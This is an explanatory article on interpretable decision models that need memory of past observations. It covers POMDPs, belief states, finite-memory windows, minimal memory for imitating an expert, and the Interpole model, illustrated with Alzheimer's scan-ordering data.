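# Interpretable models of sequential decisions that depend on memory of past observations

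## Why does memory make a decision model hard to read?

A model of sequential decisions predicts or prescribes what a decision-maker does at each step, such as which drug a doctor chooses at the fourth visit or which corridor a robot takes at the next junction. The model is interpretable if someone who knows the field can follow how it gets from the facts of the case to the action. This is easy to achieve when all the relevant information is available at the time of the decision. It is hard when the decision depends on what happened earlier, because the model then needs a memory, which machine learning by default represents as a long list of unlabelled numbers.

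### The scan-ordering task

Several papers on the subject use the same example, which comes from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American research study that follows older people, some healthy and some with failing memory. At each six-monthly visit, a doctor sees a dementia rating, and perhaps the result of an earlier brain scan, and decides whether to order an MRI. The scan is expensive but often informative. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) set out the task in the form that later work reuses.

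The rating is the "sum of boxes" version of the Clinical Dementia Rating. A clinician interviews the patient and someone close to the patient, scores six areas such as memory, orientation and personal care from 0 to 3, and adds up the scores. *The iADRS as an integrated measure of cognition and function* describes a score of 0 as normal, scores up to 4 as questionable impairment, and scores from 4.5 to the maximum of 18 as dementia, from mild to severe. Hüyük and colleagues use only these three levels. They sort scan results by the volume of the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, into below average, average and above average, and add a fourth category, "not ordered". Three ratings and four scan results give 12 possible observations per visit. Their data cover 1,737 patients, or 1,626 after they removed visits that had no rating or followed too long a gap.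 A typical patient has three visits in a row.

The word "decides" needs some caution here because ADNI is a study whose scans follow a calendar. ADNI's *Schedules and rollovers* describes a master schedule that lists the procedures for every visit and varies with the phase of the study and the participant's diagnostic group. In the first phase, ADNI's *Multisite Scanning Manual* (2010) scheduled scans for every group at 0, 6 and 12 months, which is the length of a typical record in the modelling data. The second-phase protocol, as later amended (ADNI, 2010), called for an MRI every two years whether or not the participant's diagnosis had changed. So a missing scan may reflect the calendar, or a missed appointment, as easily as a doctor's judgment. The task is still good for showing how the models work, but it is weaker evidence about how doctors think.

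### States, observations and histories

The doctor wants to know the patient's true condition, which Hüyük and colleagues take to be normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or dementia. No single visit can settle this, because a questionable rating may come from early disease or from a bad week. Its meaning also depends on whether the patient's scores were steady or declining over the previous year. This is called partial observability, which means that the latest observation does not reveal the true state, so earlier ones still matter.

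The standard mathematical model of the situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for AI researchers, drawing on older work in operations research. Its parts, with the scan task as illustration, are:

- $S$, the set of states (the three conditions), and $A$, the set of actions (order a scan, or don't).
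- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s$ gives way to state $s'$ after action $a$, such as the chance that MCI turns into dementia within six months.
- $R(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here it might be the value of an early diagnosis less the price of the scan.
- $Z$, the set of observations (the 12 combinations). Many authors write $\Omega$.
- $O(z \mid a, s')$, the probability of observing $z$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$, such as how often a scan of a patient with dementia shows a small hippocampus.
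- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If the decision-maker sees $s$ directly, $Z$ and $O$ can be dropped, and the model becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. There, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so remembering the past cannot improve the choice.

The decision-maker cannot see the state and has only the history, which is everything observed and done so far in the case, in order. At the start of step $t$, the history is $h_t = (a_1, z_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z_{t-1})$. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history, written $\pi(a \mid h)$. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced a set of recorded decisions. It need not be one person's rule. For example, *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and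 colleagues, 2024) uses the term for patterns of treatment pooled over many physicians and patients.

A model that ignores the past can choose badly when different situations look the same, as a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows. Four squares stand in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot can move east or west, and one time in ten it slips the opposite way. Without memory, it must follow the same rule in every square that is not the goal. "Always east" works well from the first square. It works badly from the fourth, where the robot pushes against the wall and reaches the goal only by slipping, which takes ten tries on average. Tossing a coin at each step reduces that average to two but makes the trip from the first square more than twice as long. A robot that remembers several failed moves east has good reason to turn round. According to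 *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026), robots that learn by imitation and react only to what their cameras show at the moment fail for the same reason.

### Why not list every history?

The most direct remedy is a table that lists the probability of a scan for each possible history. Each row is easy to read, but the number of rows grows quickly. In the scan task, the entry "not ordered" already shows the doctor's choice, so the choice adds no rows of its own, and each completed visit multiplies the number of rows by 12.

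| Completed visits | Possible histories |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 144 |
| 3 | 1,728 |
| 6 | 2,985,984 |

After three visits the table has more rows than the dataset has patients. Most of its probabilities would rest on a handful of cases or on none, and no clinician would read a table that long. In general the number of rows is $(|A| \times |Z|)^{t-1}$, where the bars mean "number of", and the scan task is about as small as such problems get. Matsson and colleagues also model the treatment of sepsis in intensive care, where doctors choose among 25 options and the median patient has 13 decision points. By the thirteenth, the past treatments alone could form about $6 \times 10^{16}$ sequences, without counting observations such as blood pressure, while the dataset has 20,932 patients. The same growth makes computation harder. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable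 Mean Field Games* (2026) treats the exponentially branching tree of histories as the main obstacle to exact calculation when a whole population acts under partial observability.

Practical models therefore compress. They replace the history with a memory $m_t$, some smaller object that they revise after every step, and choose the action from that:

$$m_{t+1} = u(m_t, a_t, z_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid m_t).$$

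*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) stresses that the policy comprises two functions, the updating mechanism $u$ and the rule for acting. Anyone who wants to read the policy has to read both. For example, "order a scan if the seventeenth number exceeds 0.3" is a simple rule for acting, but a doctor can't make sense of it without knowing what the seventeenth number means.

### From a table to a vector

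If the doctor could see the patient's true condition, the policy would fit in a table with three rows, such as a scan with probability 0.4 for normal patients, 0.9 for MCI and 0.2 for dementia (the figures are invented). A neurologist could dispute any row. With more variables, the table might become a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, but each question would still be about a named quantity.

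The usual way to add memory is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which keeps a vector of numbers and updates it at each step. The RNN that Hüyük and colleagues trained as a baseline on the scan task has a memory unit of size 64. A standard unit of that type and size, with a dozen inputs per visit, has close to 20,000 adjustable weights. Anyone can print the 64 numbers after each visit, but training shapes them only to make the final predictions accurate, so none of them has to represent a fact such as "last scan below average". That fact may be spread across dozens of the numbers, mixed with others. To trace a decision at the fifth visit back to a rating at the second, a reader would have to follow it through several rounds of nonlinear arithmetic whose intermediate results have no meaning.

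One response is post-hoc explanation, which keeps the network and adds a second method to explain its behaviour after training. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, did this with an RNN policy, using a tool that scores how much each input contributed to the output. The alternative is transparency by design, which means building the model so that its own working parts can be read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that only transparent models will do in fields like healthcare and criminal justice, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Post-hoc explanation is risky because an account simple enough to read must leave out part of what the network computes, and the reader cannot tell from the account alone which decisions it misdescribes.

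Post-hoc methods work on systems already in service and place no limits on the form of the model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on agents that learn from rewards. Among methods that yield a readable policy, it counts 54 works whose policies are readable in themselves and 34 that use readable surrogates for opaque ones. But Rudin's position looks stronger than usual for records of human decisions. The aim there is to understand the doctors, and the network only approximates them, so explaining the network afterwards adds a second approximation.

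Readability also depends on how much of the model a person has to take in. Saulières distinguishes local explanations, which account for one action, from global ones, which describe the whole policy. Matsson and colleagues found that, on records of rheumatoid arthritis, a decision tree needed around 30 end points to predict changes of treatment nearly as well as trees could. They judge that too many to grasp as a whole, though the path to any one decision is fairly short. Memory makes even local explanations harder to follow, because a path may include a test on the memory, and the reader must then also work out how the memory came to hold that value.

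### Three requirements

Hüyük and colleagues set out three requirements for a model of clinical decisions. It should be transparent by design, which they take to mean that it locates the factors behind individual decisions "in a language readily understood by domain experts". It should also handle partial observability, and it should learn from records alone, since nobody may try out policies on patients and nobody knows the true $T$ and $O$. They describe the second requirement as "prima facie at odds with the goal of transparency". Either of these two is easy to meet alone, with a short table for transparency or an RNN for partial observability.

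Pace and colleagues sorted the established approaches by the same three tests:

| Approach | Readable policy | Handles partial observability | Learns from records alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from the latest observation | yes | no | yes |
| Imitation with an RNN | no | yes | yes |
| Imitation by matching behaviour in live trials | no | no | no |
| Reward inference, standard form | no | no | no |
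| Reward inference for POMDPs | no | yes | no |
| Reward inference for POMDPs, offline | no | yes | yes |

Imitation learning treats recorded decisions as examples to copy. Its simplest version is ordinary classification, with the observation as input and the action as output, which Hüyük and colleagues grant is arguably transparent under full observability. Under partial observability, the model needs recurrence to use past observations, and recurrence removes that transparency. Even if an RNN copied the doctors perfectly, an auditor would have to explain its decisions as well as theirs, and could not ask the RNN for its reasons.

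Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, fails less obviously. It assumes that the recorded decisions were the best possible ones for some unknown reward function and infers that function. The result can be very compact, for instance that a correct diagnosis is worth ten scans. This explains the doctor's aims, but a reader can't tell from it alone whether the doctor would order another scan for a patient with a questionable rating now and an average scan a year ago. To find out, the reader would have to combine the reward function with $T$ and $O$, work out how probable each condition is given the history, and then solve the POMDP for the best action. Pace and colleagues point out that a black-box algorithm normally does this last part, so the link from observation to action is as obscure as before.

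The assumption of optimal behaviour is also a problem, because if a clinic orders too many scans out of habit, the method has to find a reward that makes the extra scans worthwhile. Hüyük and colleagues also show that when a method learns the doctor's beliefs and rewards together, a single step of the usual training procedure is at least as hard computationally as solving a POMDP. Their model, Interpole, avoids rewards, and its memory is a set of probabilities over the named conditions.

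Their case against reward functions is convincing for their own question of why a particular patient got a particular action. But someone who wants to know what a health service values, and whether it weighs cost too heavily against early detection, might well prefer a reward function.

### Who needs a readable policy

Hüyük and colleagues write mainly for auditors of medical practice. Care varies a good deal between regions and institutions, and an auditor who finds two hospitals treating similar patients differently needs to know which factors explain the difference.

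Pace and colleagues hope that models of current practice will inform new guidelines and teaching material, and they note that many clinical guidelines already take the form of decision trees. These trees tend to contain vague terms. For example, a guideline may call for a further test if the risk is "significant". Hüyük and colleagues suggest that a model of recorded decisions could quantify what doctors treat as significant in practice. Matsson and colleagues suggest that the common pattern could also be put into practice directly to reduce variation. They argue that, for this purpose, it may be enough that a doctor can check the model's reasoning for the patient at hand.

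Evaluators of new treatment policies need the behaviour policy as an ingredient in a calculation. In off-policy evaluation they estimate how a new policy $\pi$ would have performed, using only records made under the old one. The common method gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. At each step the weight is the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\hat{\pi}_b(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

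where $\hat{\pi}_b$ is the model of the behaviour policy, and the evaluator multiplies the ratios over all the steps of the case. Errors multiply too. If doctors chose the recorded treatment with probability 0.9 at each of five steps and the model puts it at 0.5, the patient's weight comes out almost 19 times too large. Readability helps because a clinician can inspect $\hat{\pi}_b$ and notice that it omits something, such as a second illness that steered doctors away from a drug and also worsened the outcome. A good overall fit can hide an omission like that.

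The policy of a robot or a trained software agent is the machine's own, not a reconstruction of what people did. Its users want to know what it will do next and why.

### Measuring the fit

Researchers usually judge these models by action matching, which measures how well a model predicts the recorded actions in cases left out of its training data.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the scan task, that means giving a higher probability to a visit where the doctor ordered a scan than to one where the doctor did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, with 1 for a scan and 0 for none. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores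 0.25.

A model can score perfectly on AUROC but not on the Brier score. Suppose it gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for three visits, and only the first led to a scan. The AUROC is 1 because the model ranks that visit highest, but the Brier score is about 0.14, mostly because the model gave 0.6 to a visit that didn't lead to a scan. Off-policy evaluation uses the probabilities, not just their ranking, so it needs more than a high AUROC. Neither measure evaluates a model's reasons, since two models can give the same probabilities but attribute the decisions to different causes.

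Even opaque models score poorly on the scan task. The RNN of Hüyük and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.18. Matsson and colleagues, using their own selection of ADNI data, got an AUROC of 0.68 from an RNN, and they suspect that differences between institutions and practitioners account for much of what the models miss. The study's scan schedule may also contribute, because the 12 observations don't record the study phase or the patient's enrollment group. A readable model that performs as well as an RNN on this task has therefore matched a weak predictor.

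## How much of the past does a decision need?

To get the best possible outcome, a decision-maker needs to remember enough of the past to judge what the true state is likely to be. A model that only has to reproduce someone's decisions may need much less, because it only needs the information those decisions depend on. Most of the theory is about achieving the best outcome, and it starts from the belief state.

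### Beliefs are enough for acting well

A belief state assigns a probability to each possible true state, given the history. For a patient in the scan task, it might be 20% normal, 70% MCI and 10% dementia. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström showed in 1965 that a decision-maker who keeps the belief state up to date can forget everything else about the past and still act optimally. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

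Bayes' rule revises the belief after each action and observation. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, which gives language-model agents an explicit belief to act on, split the revision into a prediction and a correction:

$$\bar{b}(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s), \qquad b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid a, s')\, \bar{b}(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid a, s'')\, \bar{b}(s'')}.$$

The prediction step estimates how the state has probably changed since the last observation. The correction step then gives more weight to the states in which the new observation is likely. An earlier version of the algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake, which gives wrong probabilities whenever the state can change. With patients, the same mistake would mean treating a normal result from two years ago as if it described the patient's condition today.

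Suppose the robot in the row of four squares is equally likely to be in any of the three that look alike, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). According to Kaelbling and colleagues, if it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot needs no record of these moves, because the belief already reflects them.

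Beliefs suffice because the past can affect future rewards only through the present state. The expected reward of an action, $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$, and the probability of each possible next observation depend on the history only through the belief $b$. The next belief depends only on the current one and the latest action and observation. Two patients with different histories but the same belief therefore have the same expected future rewards under any treatment plan. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. Chattopadhayay and Halder call a policy belief measurable if it gives the same action probabilities for any two histories that lead to the same belief. There is always an optimal policy of this form.

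The result requires the whole distribution over states, not just the most probable state, because a doctor who is 51% sure of MCI may want a scan that a doctor who is 99% sure would skip. It also requires the correct $T$ and $O$, which nobody knows for patients, and it covers only optimal decisions.

### Why beliefs do not make policies simple

Even with three conditions, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, so no table can list them all. A policy has to divide the triangle into regions and assign an action to each, and there can be many regions.

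Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, the best policy is to open a door if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.9, and otherwise to listen. This divides the possible beliefs into three ranges, one for each action. With two moves left, the best first move is always to listen, but the beliefs fall into five ranges, each with a different plan for the second move. In some POMDPs with no fixed end, the number of ranges is infinite.

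If the tiger problem continues indefinitely, with later rewards discounted, and the player starts with no information, the best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two reports. The player can therefore replace the belief with a small counter, whose size depends on details such as how accurate listening is. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five, because five net reports at 65% are about as convincing as two at 85% (the belief reaches roughly 96% and 97%, respectively). Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general way to bound the memory in advance from the size of the problem.

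*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews harsher, worst-case results. Computing an optimal policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Getting within a constant error of the best value is also PSPACE-hard. Finding the best policy without memory is still NP-hard, and that policy may be arbitrarily worse than the true optimum. A result more worrying for readability is that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some POMDPs have no optimal policy with a short description. Golowich and colleagues extend this result to approximately optimal policies, so for some POMDPs no method can find a compact policy that is close to optimal.

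When decisions continue without a time limit, no general algorithm can determine whether some policy keeps a system out of bad states with a probability above a given threshold. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, prove that if some policy beats the threshold, then a policy with finite memory does too. That memory can be enormous, and no formula can bound its size, because a computer could then answer the question by checking every policy up to that size.

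These results apply to worst-case POMDPs, and clinical problems may be much easier. Golowich and colleagues point out that one of the classic hardness proofs uses problems in which the decision-maker observes nothing about the state. A doctor with test results has some information about the patient's state.

### When the last few observations suffice

A common shortcut is to keep only a window of the most recent observations and actions. This works if the belief computed from the window is close to the belief based on the full history. The two can be close because new observations are informative enough to make old ones redundant, or because the state changes so much that old evidence no longer describes it.

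Golowich and colleagues analyse informative observations. They require that different beliefs about the state produce noticeably different predictions about what the decision-maker will observe. Let $O_b$ be the distribution of the observation under belief $b$. For some constant $\kappa > 0$ (they write $\gamma$, which here stands for the discount factor), every pair of beliefs must satisfy

$$\lVert O_b - O_{b'} \rVert_1 \;\geq\; \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

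where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with nothing in common. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\kappa = 1/2$.

$\kappa$ can be zero even when every pair of states produces different distributions of observations. Suppose patients with MCI have the same distribution of test results as a group that is half normal and half demented. Any two conditions can still be distinguished, but the tests cannot distinguish a patient who certainly has MCI from one who is equally likely to be normal or demented, so $\kappa = 0$. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning stays hard under the weaker, pairwise condition.

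If the condition holds at every step, they show that errors in an old belief fade exponentially. Take the true belief $b$, and a second belief $\tilde{b}$ that started $t$ steps ago from complete ignorance, with equal probability on every state, and has used the same actions and observations since. Then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert b - \tilde{b} \rVert_1 \;\leq\; (1 - \kappa^4)^t\, |S|.$$

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result as a window length. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, but with the fourth power of $1/\kappa$ (or the square, in a version with an extra logarithmic factor). The condition does not restrict how the state changes, which is useful in medicine because a clinic can often buy a better test but cannot choose how a disease progresses.

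The bound is a very loose practical guide to window length. With three conditions and $\kappa = 1/2$, it guarantees an average distance below 0.1 only after 53 steps, whereas a typical patient in the scan data has three visits. Actual forgetting may be far quicker, so the theorem is better evidence that windows can work than of how long they should be.

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, use a condition that relies on change in the state. It rests on the overlap between two probability distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome. Let $\delta(T)$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two starting states, under any action, and let $\delta(O)$ be the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. In their example, three states have next-state probabilities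 of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0, 1/4). The overlaps between pairs are 2/3, 7/12 and 1/4, so $\delta(T) = 1/4$. If

$$\alpha = (1 - \delta(T))\,(2 - \delta(O)) < 1,$$

then two beliefs that receive the same $n$ observations differ by at most $2\alpha^n$ on average, provided that the mistaken starting belief doesn't rule out any state that is really possible.

Surprisingly, this condition is easier to meet when observations are less informative, because $\delta(O)$ is larger when different states produce similar observations. Random changes in the state reduce the influence of the past, while an informative observation can amplify a small difference between two beliefs. In the three-state example, $\alpha$ is below 1 only if $\delta(O)$ exceeds 2/3.

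Slow diseases do not meet the condition $\alpha < 1$. If a healthy person cannot develop dementia within six months and a person with dementia does not recover, their next-state distributions do not overlap. Then $\delta(T) = 0$ and $\alpha$ is at least 1, however good the diagnostic tests are. A short window for such a disease has to rely on informative observations.

How much does a window cost in performance? Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, bound the loss for a policy based on a window of $N$ steps:

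$$\text{expected extra cost} \;\leq\; \frac{2\, c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t L_t.$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step, and $L_t$ is the expected distance between the true belief and the one rebuilt from the window, under the worst policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same $L$ at every step, the bound is $200\, c_{\max} L$. The total discounted cost is at most $10\, c_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $L$ is below 0.05. Lengthening the window reduces $L$, but the number of possible windows and the data needed to learn a policy grow exponentially with $N$. The number of cases a reader must consider grows the same way, so the model may also have to simplify what it keeps from each visit.

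Some decisions depend on information that no short window of recent observations contains. A patient's severe reaction to a drug at the first visit may leave no trace in later test results, yet it should still rule out the drug ten years later. This part of the patient's state never changes and later observations don't reveal it, so neither set of conditions for using a short window applies. The model has to keep that one fact but can drop almost everything else from the same visit.

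### The least memory that reproduces an expert

In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask what information a model must retain from past observations to copy a given expert exactly. The expert may be a doctor, a robot controller or any other source of decisions, and need not be optimal.

One rule lets the memory treat two histories as the same if they are compatible, meaning that they end in the same observation, the expert acts the same way after both, and they remain compatible after every continuation that could follow both. A continuation is the expert's action and the next observation. Continuations that can follow only one of the histories don't count, because observing one is enough to distinguish the two histories.

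In the main example, a robot arm sees two cues at the start. One shows whether to grasp an object from the left or the right, and the other shows which of two slots to put it in. The cues then disappear, and the robot waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it. Memory can be measured in bits, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities and two bits distinguish four.

| Stage | Bits needed for the current action | Bits the memory must hold |
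|---|---|---|
| Waiting to grasp | 0 | 2 |
| Grasping | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting to place | 0 | 1 |
| Placing | 1 | 1 |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 |

While it waits to grasp, the robot does the same thing whatever the cues were. But "left, first slot" and "left, second slot" are incompatible, because the same wait and grasp must be followed by different placements. All four combinations therefore need separate memory states. After the grasp, the side no longer affects anything, so histories that differ only in the side can merge. If the slot cue reappeared just before placement, the robot would not have to remember the slot either. Similarly, a decision model does not have to remember a patient's drug allergy if the medical chart shows it at every visit.

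The theorem makes this exact. Write $o_t$ for the observation available at the decision, $G_t$ for the group of situations with the same observation and current action, and $\Gamma_t$ for the group of compatible histories. Let $H(X \mid o_t)$ be the entropy of $X$ given the observation, the average number of bits still needed to identify $X$. Then the least possible memory is

$$H(\Gamma_t \mid o_t) \;\geq\; H(G_t \mid o_t),$$

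and a memory that stores only the group $\Gamma_t$ achieves the minimum at every step. The argument is short. If a model gives two histories the same memory state and they end in the same observation, it must act the same way after both. After any shared continuation it will again have the same memory state for both. An exact copy of the expert can therefore only merge compatible histories. Conversely, the group a history belongs to, together with the next action and observation, determines the next group, so the groups themselves work as a memory.

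This requires compatibility to be transitive, meaning that if A is compatible with B and B with C, then A is compatible with C. Compatibility isn't always transitive. Suppose A and C can both lead to a complication, after which the expert treats them differently, while B never leads to it. B is then compatible with both A and C, but A and C are not compatible with each other. If the three are equally likely, the best memory merges B with either A or C and needs 0.918 bits, compared with 1.585 bits for keeping all three separate. In general, finding the best grouping requires a search. On a navigation task with up to 384 histories per step, an exact search had not finished after 25 minutes, so Li and colleagues established the minimum from matching upper and lower bounds.

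A more serious assumption for clinical use is that the recorded history determines the expert's behaviour. Doctors also respond to how a patient looks and what relatives say, which no memory built from the record can recover. The calculation also requires a known expert and a set of possible histories that a computer can enumerate, but records contain only a sample of decisions. The theorem is therefore most useful for analysing a rule that someone has already proposed.

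### Do trained models find the small memory?

Li and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks, usually with a memory that could take only 16 values and a training penalty on the information it carried. They counted a training run as adequate if the memory kept more than 90% of the required information at the relevant steps.

In one task, the object had one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changed how the arm moved but never changed the expert's choice, so the grasp required no memory. All eight runs at every number of masses were adequate, and their memories held at most 0.10 bits during the grasp. When the researchers instead trained the memory to identify the mass, it stored as much as 8.71 bits. In another task, the expert's grasp depended only on which quarter of the range a hidden number fell into, and its placement only on which half. The requirement stayed at two bits whether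 there were 32, 128 or 512 possible numbers, and 23 of 24 runs were adequate, with memories close to two bits. A belief over all 512 possibilities would be far larger, and nearly all of it would be irrelevant to the expert's decisions.

Longer delays were much harder. In one standard test, the model sees a few bits, waits, and must then report one of them. With two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 runs succeeded. The compact memory also failed in a maze of length 100, while an ordinary RNN with 128 numbers was more reliable. In the robot task with two cues, a model with access to the entire history could still make the right decisions, so the difficulty lay in learning what to store. Extra training to predict the expert's later actions helped. With camera images and a 20-step wait, it raised the number of adequate runs from 0 to 6 out of 8 and the share of successful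 trials from 0.08 to 0.57.

Spare capacity also made a large difference. On a task that required eight memory states, none of 24 runs was adequate when the model had exactly eight states, but 23 runs were when it had 24 states. A model given only the theoretical minimum may therefore have a memory that is readable but inadequate for the task.

A small memory is not automatically readable. The 16 values are arbitrary codes, so someone still has to work out what each one stands for. With four codes in use, this is feasible by looking at which histories lead to each.

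### A rule about three tests

Consider a clinic that treats a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. The doctor sees today's result before deciding, so the memory has to cover only the two previous visits. Those have four possible patterns of results, but the rule needs just three memory states:

| Last positive before today | Decision if today's test is negative | Next state if today's test is negative |
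|---|---|---|
| One visit ago | treat | two visits ago |
| Two visits ago | treat | neither |
| Neither | don't treat | neither |

If today's test is positive, the doctor treats in every case and the next state is "one visit ago".

Three states are enough because the patterns "both positive" and "only the more recent one positive" can merge. The older result could matter only while the newer one is still within the last three tests, and the newer one already justifies treatment. No smaller number will do, as two negative results in a row demonstrate. A patient whose last positive was one visit ago gets treatment both times. If it was two visits ago, the patient gets treatment today but not next time, and if it was neither, no treatment at all. Since the same results lead to three different courses of treatment, the three states must remain separate. (A memory that also had to hold today's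 result would need a fourth.)

The saving grows with the length of the rule. "Any of the last 12 tests" needs only 12 states, although the 11 earlier results have 2,048 possible patterns. The saving also depends on the form of the rule. "At least two of the last three" needs all four patterns, because the doctor must know whether there was an earlier positive and when it will stop counting. The number of bits can be lower than the number of states suggests. If one test in ten is positive, independently of the others, the three states of the original rule carry about 0.89 bits, since most patients are in "neither".

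None of these states is a belief about the disease. Suppose the disease doesn't change over the four visits, the test is right 80% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, and each patient initially has an even chance of being ill. One patient tests positive and then negative three times. Another tests negative three times and then positive. The order of the results makes no difference to Bayes' rule here, so both have about a 6% probability of disease, but the clinic treats only the second patient.

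A model whose only memory is this belief cannot reproduce the clinic's rule, however much data it has, because it must give both patients the same probability of treatment. The theorem about sufficient beliefs is still correct, but it applies to optimal decisions, and the clinic may be following a guideline or a habit. The clinic's decisions depend on the time since the last positive result, which is a smaller memory than a probability on a continuous scale.

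## Can memory be expressed as beliefs about named states?

A belief can serve as a model's memory even when the decision-maker is wrong about some facts and makes poor decisions based on the others. Hüyük and colleagues built Interpole on this idea. Their model of a doctor has two readable parts: a rule for revising the probabilities of normal functioning, MCI and dementia after each visit, and a map from those probabilities to actions.

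### How Interpole turns a history into an action

Interpole updates the belief $b_t$ after each step with the same formula as a POMDP, but $T$, $O$ and the starting belief $b_1$ describe the doctor's view of the world rather than the world itself. For example, a doctor who overrates a scan's ability to detect disease has a mistaken $O$, and becomes too confident that a patient is healthy after a clear scan. The formula still assumes that the doctor combines evidence consistently, though it can imitate some lapses. If conditions change implausibly fast under $T$, old results get little weight, much as they would from a forgetful doctor.

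Each action has a mean vector $\mu_a$, with one number per state, adding up to 1. The closer the current belief is to an action's mean, the more likely the action:

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_{a'} \rVert^2}}.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of squared differences over the states. The inverse temperature $\eta$ measures how consistent the doctor is. At $\eta = 0$ every action is equally likely whatever the belief, and at a large $\eta$ the doctor nearly always takes the action with the nearest mean. With three conditions, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and those equally distant from two means lie on a straight line. The means therefore divide the triangle into regions with straight edges, at most one for each action.

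A case with two states, healthy and impaired, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the doctor starts with a 0.30 probability of impairment and thinks that a test detects 80% of impaired patients and gives a false positive in 10% of healthy ones. The condition doesn't change. After a positive result, the probability is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.8}{0.30 \times 0.8 + 0.70 \times 0.1} = 0.77.$$

A negative result then lowers the probability of impairment to 0.43, so the belief is (0.43, 0.57), with impairment as the first entry. Let the mean for "scan" be (0.6, 0.4) and the mean for "no scan" be (0.1, 0.9), with $\eta = 10$. The squared distances from the belief to these means are 0.056 and 0.221. Ten times the difference is 1.65, and $e^{1.65}$ gives odds of 5.2 to 1 in favour of a scan, a probability of 0.84.

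| Test results so far | Probability of impairment | Probability of a scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Negative | 0.09 | below 0.01 |
| Positive | 0.77 | above 0.99 |
| Positive, then negative | 0.43 | 0.84 |

With two actions, the squared terms cancel and the log-odds are linear in the belief. In this example, the log-odds of a scan are $20p - 7$, where $p$ is the probability of impairment. The doctor is more likely than not to order a scan once $p$ exceeds 0.35, which is halfway between the two means. A fitted boundary like this could give a numerical threshold for what a guideline calls "significant" risk.

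Different means can produce the same rule. For example, $20p - 7$ also results from $\eta = 1$ with means at 2.85 and −2.15, which are not probabilities. The model permits such values because it only requires the numbers in each mean to add up to 1. For the scan task, Hüyük and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 1 and let the distance between the means determine how sharply behaviour changes at the boundary. The boundary and its sharpness can therefore be interpreted, but a mean should not be taken as the typical belief at which doctors order scans.

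### Fitting beliefs and actions together

The analyst supplies the records and the lists of states, actions and observations. The method estimates everything else. If the true states $s_t$ were visible, the probability of one patient's record would be

$$\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid b_t) \;\times\; b_1(s_1) \prod_{t} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, O(z_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

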